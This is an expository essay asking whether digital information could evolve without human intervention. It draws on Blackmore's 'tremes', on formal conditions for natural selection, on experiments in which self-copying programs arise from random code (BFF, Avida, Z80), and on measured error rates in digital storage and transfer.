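# Could a digital information process evolve by variation and selection without human intervention?

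## What the question asks and what evolution requires

In *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, presented at a conference in Cologne in October 2014, the British psychologist Susan Blackmore asked whether machines yet copy, vary and select any digital information without human intervention. She said she did not know, and that if such information existed, people would by definition be unaware of it. It would be like "dark information", and only its use of energy and computing resources would reveal it.

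The question applies a theory about living things to computers. Evolution by natural selection, which Charles Darwin set out in 1859, happens when organisms differ, pass their differences on to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those differences. This description does not mention cells or DNA, so biologists and philosophers have applied it to molecules, human culture and computer programs.

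Blackmore's "by definition" is too strong. People can observe a process they take no part in, as a biologist with a microscope can observe the evolution of pond bacteria. Whether anyone could detect her dark information is a matter of measurement, separate from whether it could exist.

### Genes, memes and a third replicator

A replicator is information that cells, people or machines copy, and whose content affects how often they copy it. In Blackmore's account, genes were the first replicators and memes were the second. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for what people copy from one another, such as songs, skills and stories. Memes began when an early human ancestor, whose body genes had built, started to imitate sounds and actions. A product of the old replicator thus became the copying machinery for a new one. Blackmore thinks computers may repeat this step,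 because people built them to carry memes and computers can now handle information on their own. In *Tremes*, she traces the proposal to a 2008 TED lecture. She first called the new replicators "temes", for technological memes, and later "tremes".

In *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines*, Blackmore (2009) observed that books store memes and printing presses copy them, but that people still write the books and choose which ones to buy or reprint. In her 2010 essay *Temes*, she defined a teme as information that machines copy, vary and select, and she did not count human beings as machines. When commenters pressed her, she conceded that people had put nearly everything on the internet there for other people, and that a meme usually spreads because somebody liked it. She guessed that the share machines alone handle was tiny but growing. Her candidates included search engines, some anti-spam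 processes, and worms (programs that spread from machine to machine over a network without a user's help) that their creators had abandoned.

In 2009 Blackmore wrote that the third replicator was already here, but in 2014 she wrote that she did not know. Blackmore (2015), in *The Next Replicator*, described digital information as evolving all around us, and Blackmore (2018), in *Memes and tremes from biology to the future of AI*, again believed that the process was under way. The Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes*, an account of one of her talks, offers as evidence the software that Amazon and Google use to vary and select advertisements for each user. This is a weak example because the software uses people's behaviour to measure success, and a stricter reader would say that the people are doing the selecting.

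The neurologist Steven Novella (2009) raised a similar objection in *Memes and the Singularity*. He agreed that machines increasingly pass information to other machines, but he held that the cycle is not really complete without humans, who provide the information's context and use. He also doubted that anyone could say exactly when the line had been crossed, and wondered whether computer viruses might already be over it. The appeal to use is the weaker part of his case, because information can multiply without being useful to anybody, as junk mail does. But if what people want determines which information survives, they are still part of the cycle.

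In *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), a post on his blog Evolving Thoughts, the philosopher of biology John Wilkins argued that evolution needs things that reproduce and resemble their parents, but not replicators in the sense of high-fidelity digital codes. He was therefore unimpressed by the talk of a great new stage in evolution, but he wrote that if people make things that reproduce, those things will evolve too.

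### The conditions for natural selection

For the requirements of evolution, most writers cite *The Units of Selection* by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970). He named three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

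His third principle needed correcting because, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), reproductive success need not be inherited. Suppose height is heritable and tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in one generation. The next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer affects reproduction. Only the trait has to pass from parent to offspring. In Godfrey-Smith's summary, the members of a population vary, the variation causes different rates of reproduction, and offspring inherit the variation.

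For digital information the three conditions come to this:

- **Variation:** copies differ in ways that later copies can inherit.
- **Heredity:** a copy tends to share the traits of what it came from, including any changes.
- **Selection:** variants consistently leave different numbers of copies, and their traits cause the difference.

The list omits several things that people tend to associate with evolution. Bourrat (2019) notes that the standard summaries do not require perfect inheritance. Godfrey-Smith requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. The changes also do not have to be random. Selection can act on changes that someone intended as improvements, though it then explains less of the result.

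Researchers disagree more about whether evolution requires scarcity. Lewontin thought it unnecessary, because two bacterial strains growing in an excess of broth undergo selection if one divides faster. The computer scientist Chrystopher Nehaniv, in *Self-Replication, Evolvability and Asynchronicity in Stochastic Worlds* (2005), makes finite resources and finite lifespans a fourth axiom because they produce competition, which he regards as part of what makes evolution creative. The disagreement matters little for computers, where storage and processor time soon run out.

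More importantly, Nehaniv's axioms also presuppose well-defined individuals. He denies that ordinary software development has them, because a program changes from version to version but there is no population of parents and offspring. Blackmore's search engines have a similar problem. A page of search results is a new combination that a machine has selected, but the next page is not a copy of it that keeps its changes. Copying, variation and selection must all act on the same line of descent, so it is not enough for computers to do each of them separately.

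### A worked example, with R and drift

A self-copying program is one that, when run, produces another working copy of itself. One such program might send itself to other machines and stop trying to reach a machine after two failed attempts. If a copying error changes the two to a three, that copy and all its descendants will make up to three attempts. The population now has variation and heredity. If the third attempt sometimes succeeds, a three-attempt copy might produce an average of 1.2 new working copies before it stops, compared with 1.1 for a two-attempt copy. With 100 of each at the start, there would be about 619 three-attempt copies and 259 two-attempt copies after ten rounds, and the three-attempt share would have risen from 50% to 70%. This change in share is selection, even though nobody chose between the variants and both grew in number.

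The figures 1.2 and 1.1 are reproduction numbers (R), the average number of new working copies that each copy produces before it stops. A population grows when R is above 1, but selection can occur even while it shrinks. If better firewalls cut the two figures to 0.9 and 0.6, the three-attempt variant would make up 88% of the population after five rounds, but only about 67 of the original 200 copies would be left, and those would soon disappear too.

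R also leaves out speed. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that each split into two, one type after a day and the other after two days. Both have an R of 2. To find how fast each grows, he solves a standard equation for λ, the factor by which a type multiplies per day:

1 = Σ λ^(−x) · l(x) · m(x)

Here l(x) is the chance of reaching age x, m(x) is the number of offspring at that age, and the sum runs over all ages. For the faster type the equation reduces to 1 = 2/λ, so λ is 2. For the slower type it reduces to 1 = 2/λ², so λ is √2, or about 1.41. If these were programs, a single copy of the faster one would have 1,024 descendants after ten days, and a copy of the slower one would have 32. Comparing variants therefore requires counting copies per unit of time as well as per lifetime.

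Shares can also change through luck alone, which biologists call drift. Two variants of a program might each be on two machines and differ only in a line that never runs, so neither has an advantage. If a power cut wipes two of the four machines at random, there is a one in three chance that both held the same variant, which is then gone for good. Luck matters less in a large population. If the power cut wiped half of 200 machines, the shares would typically move by three or four percentage points.

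A harmless trait can also spread because it occurs alongside a useful one. If the three-attempt copies also happened to carry a different file name, that name would go from 50% to 70% without helping. A rising share therefore does not by itself show that a trait is under selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed a statistical way to separate selection from drift, which is to calculate each individual's expected number of offspring and attribute to chance any change that comes from departures from that number. Godfrey-Smith was not persuaded, because an outcome can match its expected value by accident. He asks instead whether differences in the trait helped cause the differences in reproduction. For the example program, that means showing that third attempts do get through.

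### Five kinds of human involvement

"Without any human intervention" can rule out at least five different things, which form a ladder from the remote to the immediate:

1. People wrote the ancestor.
2. People built the hardware and power it.
3. People trigger each copy.
4. People make the changes.
5. People choose the survivors.

The last three matter for Blackmore's question because they are copying, variation and selection. If people do any of them, the process depends on human intervention in the sense she meant. It may still be evolution, so whether a process evolves and whether it does so without people need separate answers. Dogs evolve even though breeders choose the survivors, and Godfrey-Smith notes that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

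It matters much less whether a human wrote the process or built the hardware it runs on. The three conditions for evolution don't depend on where the first copy came from or who owns the copying machinery. Biological viruses evolve quickly even though they need the machinery of the cells they infect to copy themselves. Wilkins makes the same point about DNA, which does nothing in a test tube except slowly degrade. It needs a cell, and the cell needs suitable surroundings.

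Lewontin reports experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues that come close to the digital case. They mixed the building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and some of the mutants multiplied faster than the original. One of them resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, this mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so in twenty minutes the ratio of mutant to original grew about 35-fold. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Lewontin counted the result as a clear demonstration of natural selection, even though the experimenters had supplied the template, the enzyme, the building blocks and the chemical.

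Nehaniv describes two kinds of computer experiment that the ladder separates. In a genetic algorithm, a program scores a population of candidate solutions with a rule that people wrote, copies the better ones more often, and alters them at random. In Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray created around 1989, self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. Nehaniv calls this natural selection because no rule scores the programs.

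| | Printed book | Genetic algorithm | Tierra | Spiegelman's RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | An author | A programmer or a random draw | A programmer | Experimenters add one molecule |
| Machinery and energy | People | People | People | Experimenters |
| Trigger for each copy | A publisher's order | The algorithm | The programs themselves | The enzyme |
| Source of changes | Authors and editors | Random alterations | Random errors | Copying errors |
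| What decides survival | Readers and publishers | A rule that people wrote | Competition for memory and processor time | Copying speed, in conditions that people set |

Tierra and the RNA meet the criteria in the three rows that matter (copying, variation and selection), although people designed their surroundings, including Tierra's error rate. Setting an error rate is not the same as making a change, because nobody picks which instruction will change. The genetic algorithm meets the criteria for copying and variation but not for selection, because people chose its scoring rule in advance.

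Some cases fall between these levels of human involvement. A person who opens an infected attachment triggers a copy unintentionally, much as a person with a cold spreads it by sneezing. A worm that spreads without a click is clearer evidence of copying without human intervention. People can also affect which variants survive without choosing them. A doctor prescribes an antibiotic to kill all the bacteria, but resistant ones can survive. There is dispute over how far this applies to AI systems, which companies keep or discard on purpose.

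Even a process that is free of people on the last three rungs can depend on them heavily for its upkeep. The roboticist Alan Winfield, commenting on Blackmore's essay, described robots in Bristol that imitate one another's movements. The imitation is imperfect, which gives variation; the robots' own software picks which observed behaviours to repeat; and later imitations inherit features of earlier ones. Their batteries last about an hour and a half. That limits how long the process can run unaided, but while it runs the three conditions hold. (Blackmore was unsure whether to count the robots, since what they copy is movement and sound and not digital information.)

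### The stricter demand that computers replicate themselves

The geneticist Walter Bodmer (2022), in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, sets a much stricter requirement. He recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to convince him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. Bodmer holds that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate themselves completely, without people, and keep getting better at it. By that standard, computers would have to reproduce their hardware as well as their software. A program can copy itself onto a million servers, but people still have to make the servers and their chips and run the power stations.

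Bodmer and Blackmore are asking about different populations. Bodmer's individuals are computers, while Blackmore's are pieces of information whose environment is computers, as a virus's is the cell. Bodmer's own principle supports Blackmore's looser reading, since he writes that any replicating system is subject to natural selection if heritable variants with differing capacities to replicate can arise in it. A self-copying program can meet that condition without building anything. Bodmer also requires continual improvement, which goes beyond the usual conditions. Godfrey-Smith's summary of those conditions covers a single episode of selection as well as a long accumulation of them.

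The strict reading does fit another question, whether digital evolution could continue if people stopped supporting it. Blackmore treated that as a later stage. In 2009 she wrote that temes still needed people to build their machines and run the power stations, and that people would become dispensable only once the machines could replicate themselves.

Bodmer has good reason to separate replication from "recursive self-improvement", the idea of an AI system repeatedly making itself more capable. A system that rewrites itself in place leaves no offspring, so there is no population in which one variant could come to outnumber another.

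## Copying: how self-copying programs arise from random code

Natural selection can improve a self-copying program, but it cannot produce the first one, because there are no copies for selection to act on until a self-copier exists. In Tierra, a programmer wrote the first self-copier. Other experiments have shown that one can arise without a programmer writing it, at least in a closed computer world, meaning a simulated computer in which programs can copy, change and compete but cannot leave.

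The idea is older than the recent experiments. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts John von Neumann and Christopher Langton, who each engineered individual self-copying patterns, with Nils Barricelli, who let such patterns form among many simple interacting elements. In 1996 Andrew Pargellis reported self-copying programs that arose from random code. The best-known recent case uses a much larger population and a more unusual programming language.

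### The Computational Life experiment

In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google and the University of Chicago described an experiment in which they filled a simulated computer with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The computer ran these strings as code in BFF, a variant of the deliberately tiny programming language Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands, and the interpreter (the software that runs the code) skips the rest. Any string of bytes therefore runs, although nearly all do nothing useful.

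The procedure is short, as Knierim, Versari and colleagues explain in *BFF* (2026), a follow-up from Google:

1. The simulator picks two programs at random and joins them end to end, which makes a string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs this string as a single program, with an upper limit on the number of steps in case of an infinite loop.
3. It cuts the string in the middle and puts both halves back into the population, including any changes that the run has made.

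In the standard version of the 2024 experiment, the simulator also changed a small fraction of all bytes at random.

The programs can alter themselves and each other because commands and data sit on the same strip of memory. BFF has two movable positions on this strip, called heads. Its commands move the heads, raise or lower the byte under a head, copy a byte from one head to the other, and repeat a stretch of code. Suppose the first program happens to contain a loop that copies one byte into the second program's half, moves both heads forward and starts again. When the simulator cuts the strip, both halves hold the same program, and each copy can then overwrite other programs.

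No step scores the programs or rewards copying. The number of programs stays fixed, so each new copy replaces an existing program. A program that copies itself over its partners therefore becomes more common.

The team ran the experiment 1,000 times with different random starts. In about 40% of the runs, self-copiers took over within 16,000 rounds, or roughly a billion joint executions. They might have taken over later in the other runs, so the 40% figure depends on the 16,000-round cutoff.

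Self-copying programs also took over without random mutations. Programs that cannot yet copy themselves still write bytes into one another when they run together, which creates new code.

### How the team detected a takeover

With 131,072 programs and a billion executions, nobody could look for self-copiers by eye. The team used a measure that it called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = H − K/n, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

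Here n is the number of bytes in the whole population, about 8.4 million, and pᵢ is the share of those bytes that have the value i. H is the Shannon entropy, which is high when the population uses many byte values about equally often, whatever their order. K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the entire population. No general method can calculate K, so the team instead used the size of the population after compressing it with an ordinary file compressor.

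The measure detects order that comes from repeated sequences, which copying produces. Random bytes use all 256 values equally and do not compress, so H and K/n are both about 8 bits per byte and the difference is about 0. If every byte were zero, both terms would be close to 0, and so would the difference. But if copies of one program with 64 different byte values filled every place, H would be 6 bits per byte while the compressed population would take up almost no room, so the measure would be close to 6.

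It has two blind spots. A self-copier that appears and dies out before spreading leaves no mark on the population as a whole. The measure also responds weakly to a self-copier with monotonous code: a program that alternated between two byte values could never push it above 1, even if it filled the entire population. (Programs very like this turned up in a later experiment.)

### How much random search explains

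*Computational Life* presented interaction between programs as an effective way to find self-copiers. Two of its authors have since helped test a more mundane explanation, that self-copiers are common enough in BFF for random search to find them.

Knierim and colleagues first built a direct detector for self-copying programs. It runs a candidate program next to random bytes, then runs what the program left in the other half next to fresh random bytes, and continues for five generations. It does this in several separate chains and counts how many of the 64 byte positions agree across them. A program that scores 48 or more counts as a self-copier. The threshold allows imperfect copies because many bytes in a working self-copier do nothing.

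Over 100 runs, ordinary BFF interaction took an average of 2.5 million interactions, or 5 million programs tested, to produce its first self-copier. Drawing programs at random, with every byte value equally likely, took 29 million programs. At that rate, about one in 220 starting populations of the size used in 2024 would contain a self-copier before any program ran, although the 2024 dialect of BFF was somewhat different.

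Random search became much faster when the researchers changed the odds of drawing each byte. When they used the byte frequencies that BFF writes shortly before a takeover, the search needed 1.7 million programs. When they made half of all bytes commands, it needed 450,000. Adding the value 64 to the favoured group cut this to 94,000, because that value helps to set the two heads exactly one program-length apart.

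Generating a fresh random program changes far more bytes than an interaction does, which in this dialect alters between 1% and 2% of the bytes until a takeover begins. The team therefore also tried changing existing programs gradually. When they changed 1% of the bytes at a time, with all values equally likely, the search needed 440 million programs, 88 times as many as interaction needed. With the best of the hand-tuned distributions, it needed just under a million.

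The paper concludes that "distributionally tuned" random mutation is at least as powerful as interaction in BFF, but that conclusion depends heavily on the tuning. A person who knew what a BFF self-copier needs chose the two best distributions. Without such help, interaction was 6 to 88 times faster than mutation in the comparisons above. The results still weaken the idea that programs must build up a self-copier from smaller pieces that have already proved useful. They also show that blind chance is enough given time, since even the slowest search found a self-copier.

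A process that changes each program separately can produce a self-copier but cannot spread it through the population, because nothing carries a copy into another program's place. Knierim and colleagues also ran the interacting system while cancelling any interaction that joined already-assembled stretches of code into longer ones beyond a set limit. Self-copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest of the ordinary limits, but they could no longer take over. R therefore depends on the mixing, even though random search can supply the first copy.

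### How rare self-copiers are

BFF is only one language, and its searches sampled a tiny part of the possible programs. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) describes an exhaustive search in Avida, another closed computer world in which programs evolve. Each instruction in an Avida program is one of 26, so there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, programs that are eight instructions long. The team tested all of them and found 914 that could copy themselves and start a growing population. They found none among the programs with seven instructions, and earlier searches had found none with five or six.

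Dividing 209 billion by 914 gives one self-copier in about 228 million programs. It would be natural to expect longer self-copiers to be far rarer, since each extra instruction multiplies the number of possible programs by 26. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, had already sampled longer programs, and C G and Adami (2021), in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*, later tested every program of length nine. Their counts go the other way:

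| Length in instructions | Programs tested | Self-copiers | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | All 209 billion | 914 | 1 in 228 million |
| 9 | All 5.43 trillion | 36,171 | 1 in 150 million |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 | 1 in 17 million |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 | 1 in 9 million |
| 100 | 300 million at random | 17 | 1 in 18 million |

Self-copiers became about 24 times more common as program length increased from 8 to 30 instructions. Most of the instructions in a long self-copier do nothing, so they can be almost anything. Going from 8 instructions to 9 multiplied the number of possible programs by 26 but the number of self-copiers by about 40, partly because a spare instruction can often go either before or after the working code.

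Adami and LaBar express this with a formula for the chance P that a random program copies itself:

P = D^(−I)

D is the number of different instructions and I is the information content, roughly the number of instructions that have to be exactly right. For Avida, I is 5.9 at length 8 and 4.9 at length 30. The formula does not include total length, but length still has some influence because a longer program has more positions for the working code and more chances to contain an instruction that breaks it. The second effect may explain the fall at length 100, though 17 finds are too few for a precise estimate.

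The difference between a program's length and its information content greatly affects search time. Avida's standard hand-written self-copier has 15 instructions. Finding that exact program would take 1,000 processors about 50,000 years, with each testing a million programs per second. One such processor would find some self-copier of the same length in about 17 seconds on average.

The chance that a random Avida program of length 8 copies itself is about 1 in 2^28, or 28 bits, which is the chance of correctly calling 28 coin tosses in a row. At length 30 the figure is about 23 bits, and for BFF with unbiased random bytes it is about 25. Finding a self-copier at these odds would be hard for a person, but a computer can easily try enough random programs to do it.

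We can infer little about program code in general from these numbers, because they describe two languages that people designed. All 914 of the shortest Avida self-copiers contain the same three instructions: one copies a single instruction, one reserves memory for an offspring, and one splits the offspring off. Avida's designers put those operations in the language. As Adami and LaBar point out, if a single instruction meant "replicate the entire sequence", self-copiers would be very easy to find.

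### Languages in which copying does not start

*Computational Life* also reports self-copiers arising in other languages, including the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor from the 1970s. Reproduction can also emerge in systems whose programs don't run step by step. *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025) describes a rebuilt version of AlChemy, a system in which expressions representing mathematical functions collide and produce new expressions. In runs with up to a million expressions and 100 million collisions, reproduction can emerge without anyone building it in, and it is spread across many expressions instead of belonging to one program.

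In the 2024 study's experiments, no self-copiers arose in one minimal language, although they are possible in it. The language has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to another part of the program if the result is zero or less.

The likely reason is that a program without a copy command has to build copying out of subtractions, so more bytes must be right at the same time. In BFF, one program in 29 million is a self-copier, which is about the frequency expected if three bytes must be exactly right. If a language needed ten, self-copiers would be rarer by a factor of 256⁷, or about 70 million billion. No experiment would find one by unguided search, and running it longer would not show whether self-copiers were impossible or only very rare.

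Some systems can carry out every computation but cannot host self-copying patterns. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proves this by constructing a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together by a fixed local rule. Small moving "heads" read and write the cells, and a single head can perform any computation. But each head marks the cells it visits, and a head stops for good if it meets another head or enters cells that another has marked. No information passes between heads, so no head can create a second one or make use of an existing one, and the paper shows that no active pattern can multiply without limit.

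A self-copier therefore needs both computing power and a way to turn something outside itself into a copy. In BFF, it copies itself into the other half of the joined string.

### How the method of copying evolved

The experiments so far end roughly when self-copiers appear. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) followed what happened next and asked whether programs could evolve another ability while evolving the ability to copy themselves.

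The experiment used 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, divided among 32 grids. Each grid had its own polynomial, a formula such as n² + n. Before a program could interact, the simulator gave it three numbers and checked whether it returned the polynomial's values for them. A program that answered correctly interacted with a probability of up to 1, reduced slightly for long calculations, and one that failed interacted with a probability of 0.3. The simulator then joined the program to a partner, usually a neighbour, and ran the combined 64 bytes, much as in BFF. In each round, every program also had a 1 in 64 chance of a random change to one of its bytes.

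Solving the polynomial only gave a program more opportunities to run next to another one. These opportunities produced no copies if the program could not copy itself.

In 100 runs of a million rounds, self-copying and correct answers consistently emerged together. The first self-copiers to dominate used pairs of instructions that load two bytes and push them into the partner's memory. They had no loop, so they needed all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could calculate but not copy, so the number of solved polynomials fell.

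A better design later replaced them. The Z80 has an instruction called LDIR that copies a block of memory, and a self-copier can need only four bytes to set it up and trigger it. The other 28 bytes are free for calculation. They also make copying less likely to break, since a random change to one byte hits the copying code only one time in eight. A change to the free bytes doesn't harm copying, and LDIR passes it on to the next copy. These changes are variation and their transmission is heredity, in the sense defined earlier, and nobody programmed either into the simulator.

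The researchers then removed the polynomial tasks and let every program interact. LDIR self-copiers still took over, but more slowly. This is good evidence that the tasks sped up the takeover, because programs without tasks had more opportunities to interact. When the researchers disabled LDIR and similar instructions, leaving only one that copies a single byte at a time, the populations with tasks evolved a loop around that instruction. Without tasks, this change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

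People influenced selection here by choosing the polynomials and the reward, but they played no part in the copying. In the version without tasks, which removes that reward, one way of copying displaces another because it survives errors better.

Populations solved more of the harder polynomials when the simulator made perfect copies of programs automatically than when programs also had to copy themselves. Someone who wants useful programs would therefore do better to build copying into the simulator, which may be one reason why closed worlds like this one remain research tools.

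### What people still supplied

People made the conditions in which a self-copier could arise in these experiments, though nobody wrote the first one. They chose an instruction set in which copying takes few instructions, and they wrote an interpreter that runs almost any string of bytes. In the Z80 experiment, an address past the end of the 64 bytes wraps round to the beginning, so a stray write lands somewhere harmless or even useful. People also kept the computers powered and set the simulator to keep joining programs at random.

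Cotler and colleagues consider self-copiers in BFF and Tierra limited because they copy only their own descriptions and rely on the interpreter to turn those descriptions into something active. They compare such a program with a quine, a program that prints its own text. The printed text does nothing until other machinery runs it. Von Neumann's design also built that machinery. The BFF programs are still replicators, as viruses are, but they depend on an existing interpreter to run their copies.

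In BFF, the mixing rule guarantees that every string in the population, whether or not it is a meaningful program, gets a turn to run with access to another program's memory. An ordinary operating system instead gives each running program its own area of memory and normally stops it from writing outside that area. It runs a file when a user or another program launches it, and it never picks two files at random, joins them, runs the result and saves the halves over the originals.

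Most random data would not run as a program. On Linux, for example, a compiled program has to begin with four fixed bytes, which a random file would match about once in 4.3 billion tries. A random string is more likely to be a self-copier in BFF than a random file is to meet this one requirement, and the file would still have to contain working code. Disks hold enormous numbers of files, but nothing is running them to see whether they work.

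A self-copying program is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance on ordinary computers, and the experiments give no reason to expect one. Blackmore's question does not depend on one arising by chance, because programmers have been releasing worms, which copy themselves, since the 1980s.

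## Variation: accidental change in ordinary software and computer viruses

A worm copies itself without human help, but evolution also needs variation. Computer engineers have worked for decades to prevent accidental changes, because one wrong bit can crash a program or corrupt its results.

### Why digital copies rarely differ

Repeated photocopying steadily degrades an image because each copy reproduces the blemishes of the last and adds its own. Digital copies don't degrade this way because a computer stores each bit as one of two states. If a voltage that represents 1 drops slightly, the circuit still reads it as 1 and writes a full-strength 1 into the copy. A disturbance changes the copy only if it is large enough to turn one state into the other.

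Computers also check for disturbances large enough to cause errors. A simple way to correct errors is to store every bit three times and take a majority vote, so one flipped bit does no harm. Error-correcting memory does something similar with far fewer extra bits. Networks mostly detect errors instead of correcting them. The sender calculates a short number from the data, called a checksum, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the receiver discards the data and the sender sends it again, so the error delays the data without creating a variant.

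Shannigrahi and Partridge write in *Big Data, Transmission Errors, and the Internet* that a good check of x bits should miss a random error about once in 2ˣ cases, or once in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit check. TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers, has a 16-bit checksum. It should miss one error in 65,536, but in some cases it works no better than a 10-bit check, which would miss one in 1,024.

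Small errors are the least likely to get past the checks on transmitted data. TCP's checksum always catches a single flipped bit. The cyclic redundancy check, which Shannigrahi and Partridge recommend, catches every unbroken run of wrong bits shorter than the check itself. The smallest changes are probably also the least likely to break a program.

### Measured error rates

*DRAM Errors in the Wild*, a study of memory in Google's servers over two and a half years, reports 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours for each megabit. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte program that stayed in memory permanently would have an average of one error every two to six years.

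That average is misleading because errors affected only about one memory module in twelve in a given year. Even at the lower rate, an affected one-gigabyte module would average about 22,000 errors a year, which suggests that the same faulty spots fail repeatedly. If a bad module has only one such spot, a 100-kilobyte program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occupying it, and the average wait for an error is closer to 125,000 years. The true figure depends on how widely the faults are scattered. In servers, error-correcting memory repairs most errors without affecting the software, and when it cannot repair one, Google shuts down the machine and replaces the module. Many home computers lack this protection.

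Processors correct fewer of their own errors. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Facebook engineers reported hundreds of processors that gave wrong results without warning, and noted that the circuits that do the calculating have very little error correction. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one in every thousand chips at Google has a manufacturing defect that causes such errors. In its tests, defective processors gave a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days. Averaged over all chips, including healthy ones, that is roughly one wrong output per chip every 140 years. Most wrong outputs would spoil a calculation but leave the program itself unchanged. A wrong output would create a variant only if the calculation was part of copying the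 program, such as compressing it.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises two studies of data storage. In 2007 the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes of data over six months and found 128 megabytes of permanent corruption, a little over one byte in a billion. CERN counted 500 errors. If these account for all the damage, each corrupted an average of 256 kilobytes, which would destroy a small program and leave no working variant. The storage company NetApp followed 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months and recorded over 400,000 cases in which data did not match its checksum. The disk controllers did not detect 30,000 of these, which were found only when the system later reread the disks to look for errors.

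In *Cross-Geography Scientific Data Transferring Trends and Behavior*, Liu, Kettimuthu and colleagues (2018) provide the most useful figure for self-copying programs, because it covers the whole transfer from one disk to another. They analysed four years of records from Globus, a service that scientists use to move data. After a transfer, Globus rereads each file at both ends and compares 32-bit checksums, unless the user turns this check off. Of 3.3 million transfers with this check, 27,251 (one in 121) had at least one mismatch, and there was about one mismatch for every 1.26 terabytes. TCP's own checksum had not prevented these errors. Some mismatches were probably false alarms, because editing a file during the transfer also causes a mismatch.

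Scientific transfers stand in for ordinary internet traffic here because, as Shannigrahi and Partridge note, the last large study of internet errors was 20 years old when they wrote. Errors also come in bursts. An engineer's account of a fault at Twitter, *checksum failure is a kernel bug*, reports that on most days none of the company's machines received a packet with a bad TCP checksum, but that one faulty switch corrupted about 10% of the packets that passed through it.

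### How many copies before one contains an error

One error per 1.26 terabytes is one per 10 trillion bits, so the error rate per bit, u, is about 10⁻¹³. For a program of 100 kilobytes, the length L is 800,000 bits, and the chance that a copy contains an error is:

1 − (1 − u)^L ≈ uL ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁸

This is about one copy in 12.6 million. In the experiment by Cicala and colleagues, the chance of a random change in each round was 1 in 64, about 200,000 times higher, even though the programs were only 32 bytes long.

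An altered copy is likely to appear sooner in a larger population. In a single line of descent in which each program makes one copy a day, an altered copy would take about 34,500 years to appear on average. A million programs copying at the same rate would produce one about every 13 days.

Altered copies become far rarer if the software also compares a 32-bit checksum of the whole file, as Globus does. About one error in 4.3 billion gets past this check, so only one copy in 54 quadrillion would be wrong. The million programs would then produce one altered copy about every 150 million years. Shannigrahi and Partridge calculate a higher rate, one undetected error in 520 billion transfers, because scientists send much larger files, with an average Globus transfer of 63.5 gigabytes.

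A worm does not have to check its own file, so the first figure is more relevant. Even that figure may be too low for a worm that copies itself from the unprotected memory of a home computer, because memory faults could add more errors.

### Eigen's error threshold

Biologists often worry about the opposite problem, too many errors. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that selection cannot preserve a sequence that is too long for the accuracy of its copying. Suppose the best sequence in a population produces σ times as many copies as its competitors do on average. Only a fraction (1 − u)^L of its copies are free of errors, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. The best sequence can persist only if σ · e^(−uL) is greater than 1, and rearranging this gives the maximum length:

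L < ln σ / u

Beyond this length, errors destroy the best sequence faster than its advantage can replace it.

The three-attempt and two-attempt programs in the earlier worked example have reproduction numbers of 1.2 and 1.1, so σ is about 1.09 and ln σ is about 0.087. With u at 10⁻¹³, the maximum length is about 870 billion bits, or 110 gigabytes. A 100-kilobyte program is about a millionth of that length.

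This holds even under much worse assumptions. Suppose the program spends a day in unprotected memory before each copy, and memory errors are spread evenly and occur at the top of the range in the Google study. Then u is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ and the maximum length is 6.5 megabytes, still 65 times the program's length.

Copying errors are therefore not a threat to useful traits in software. Eigen's formula has no corresponding lower limit at which evolution stops. As u falls, new variants become rarer, and most of the time selection has nothing to act on.

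### What happens to an altered program

An altered copy contributes to evolution only if it can still copy itself. One misplaced character can stop a program from running. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, cite earlier work in which the machine code of ordinary PCs tolerated only a fraction of a percent of random changes. They report that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of changes are neutral, a range that designers of closed computer worlds achieve with specially tolerant instruction sets.

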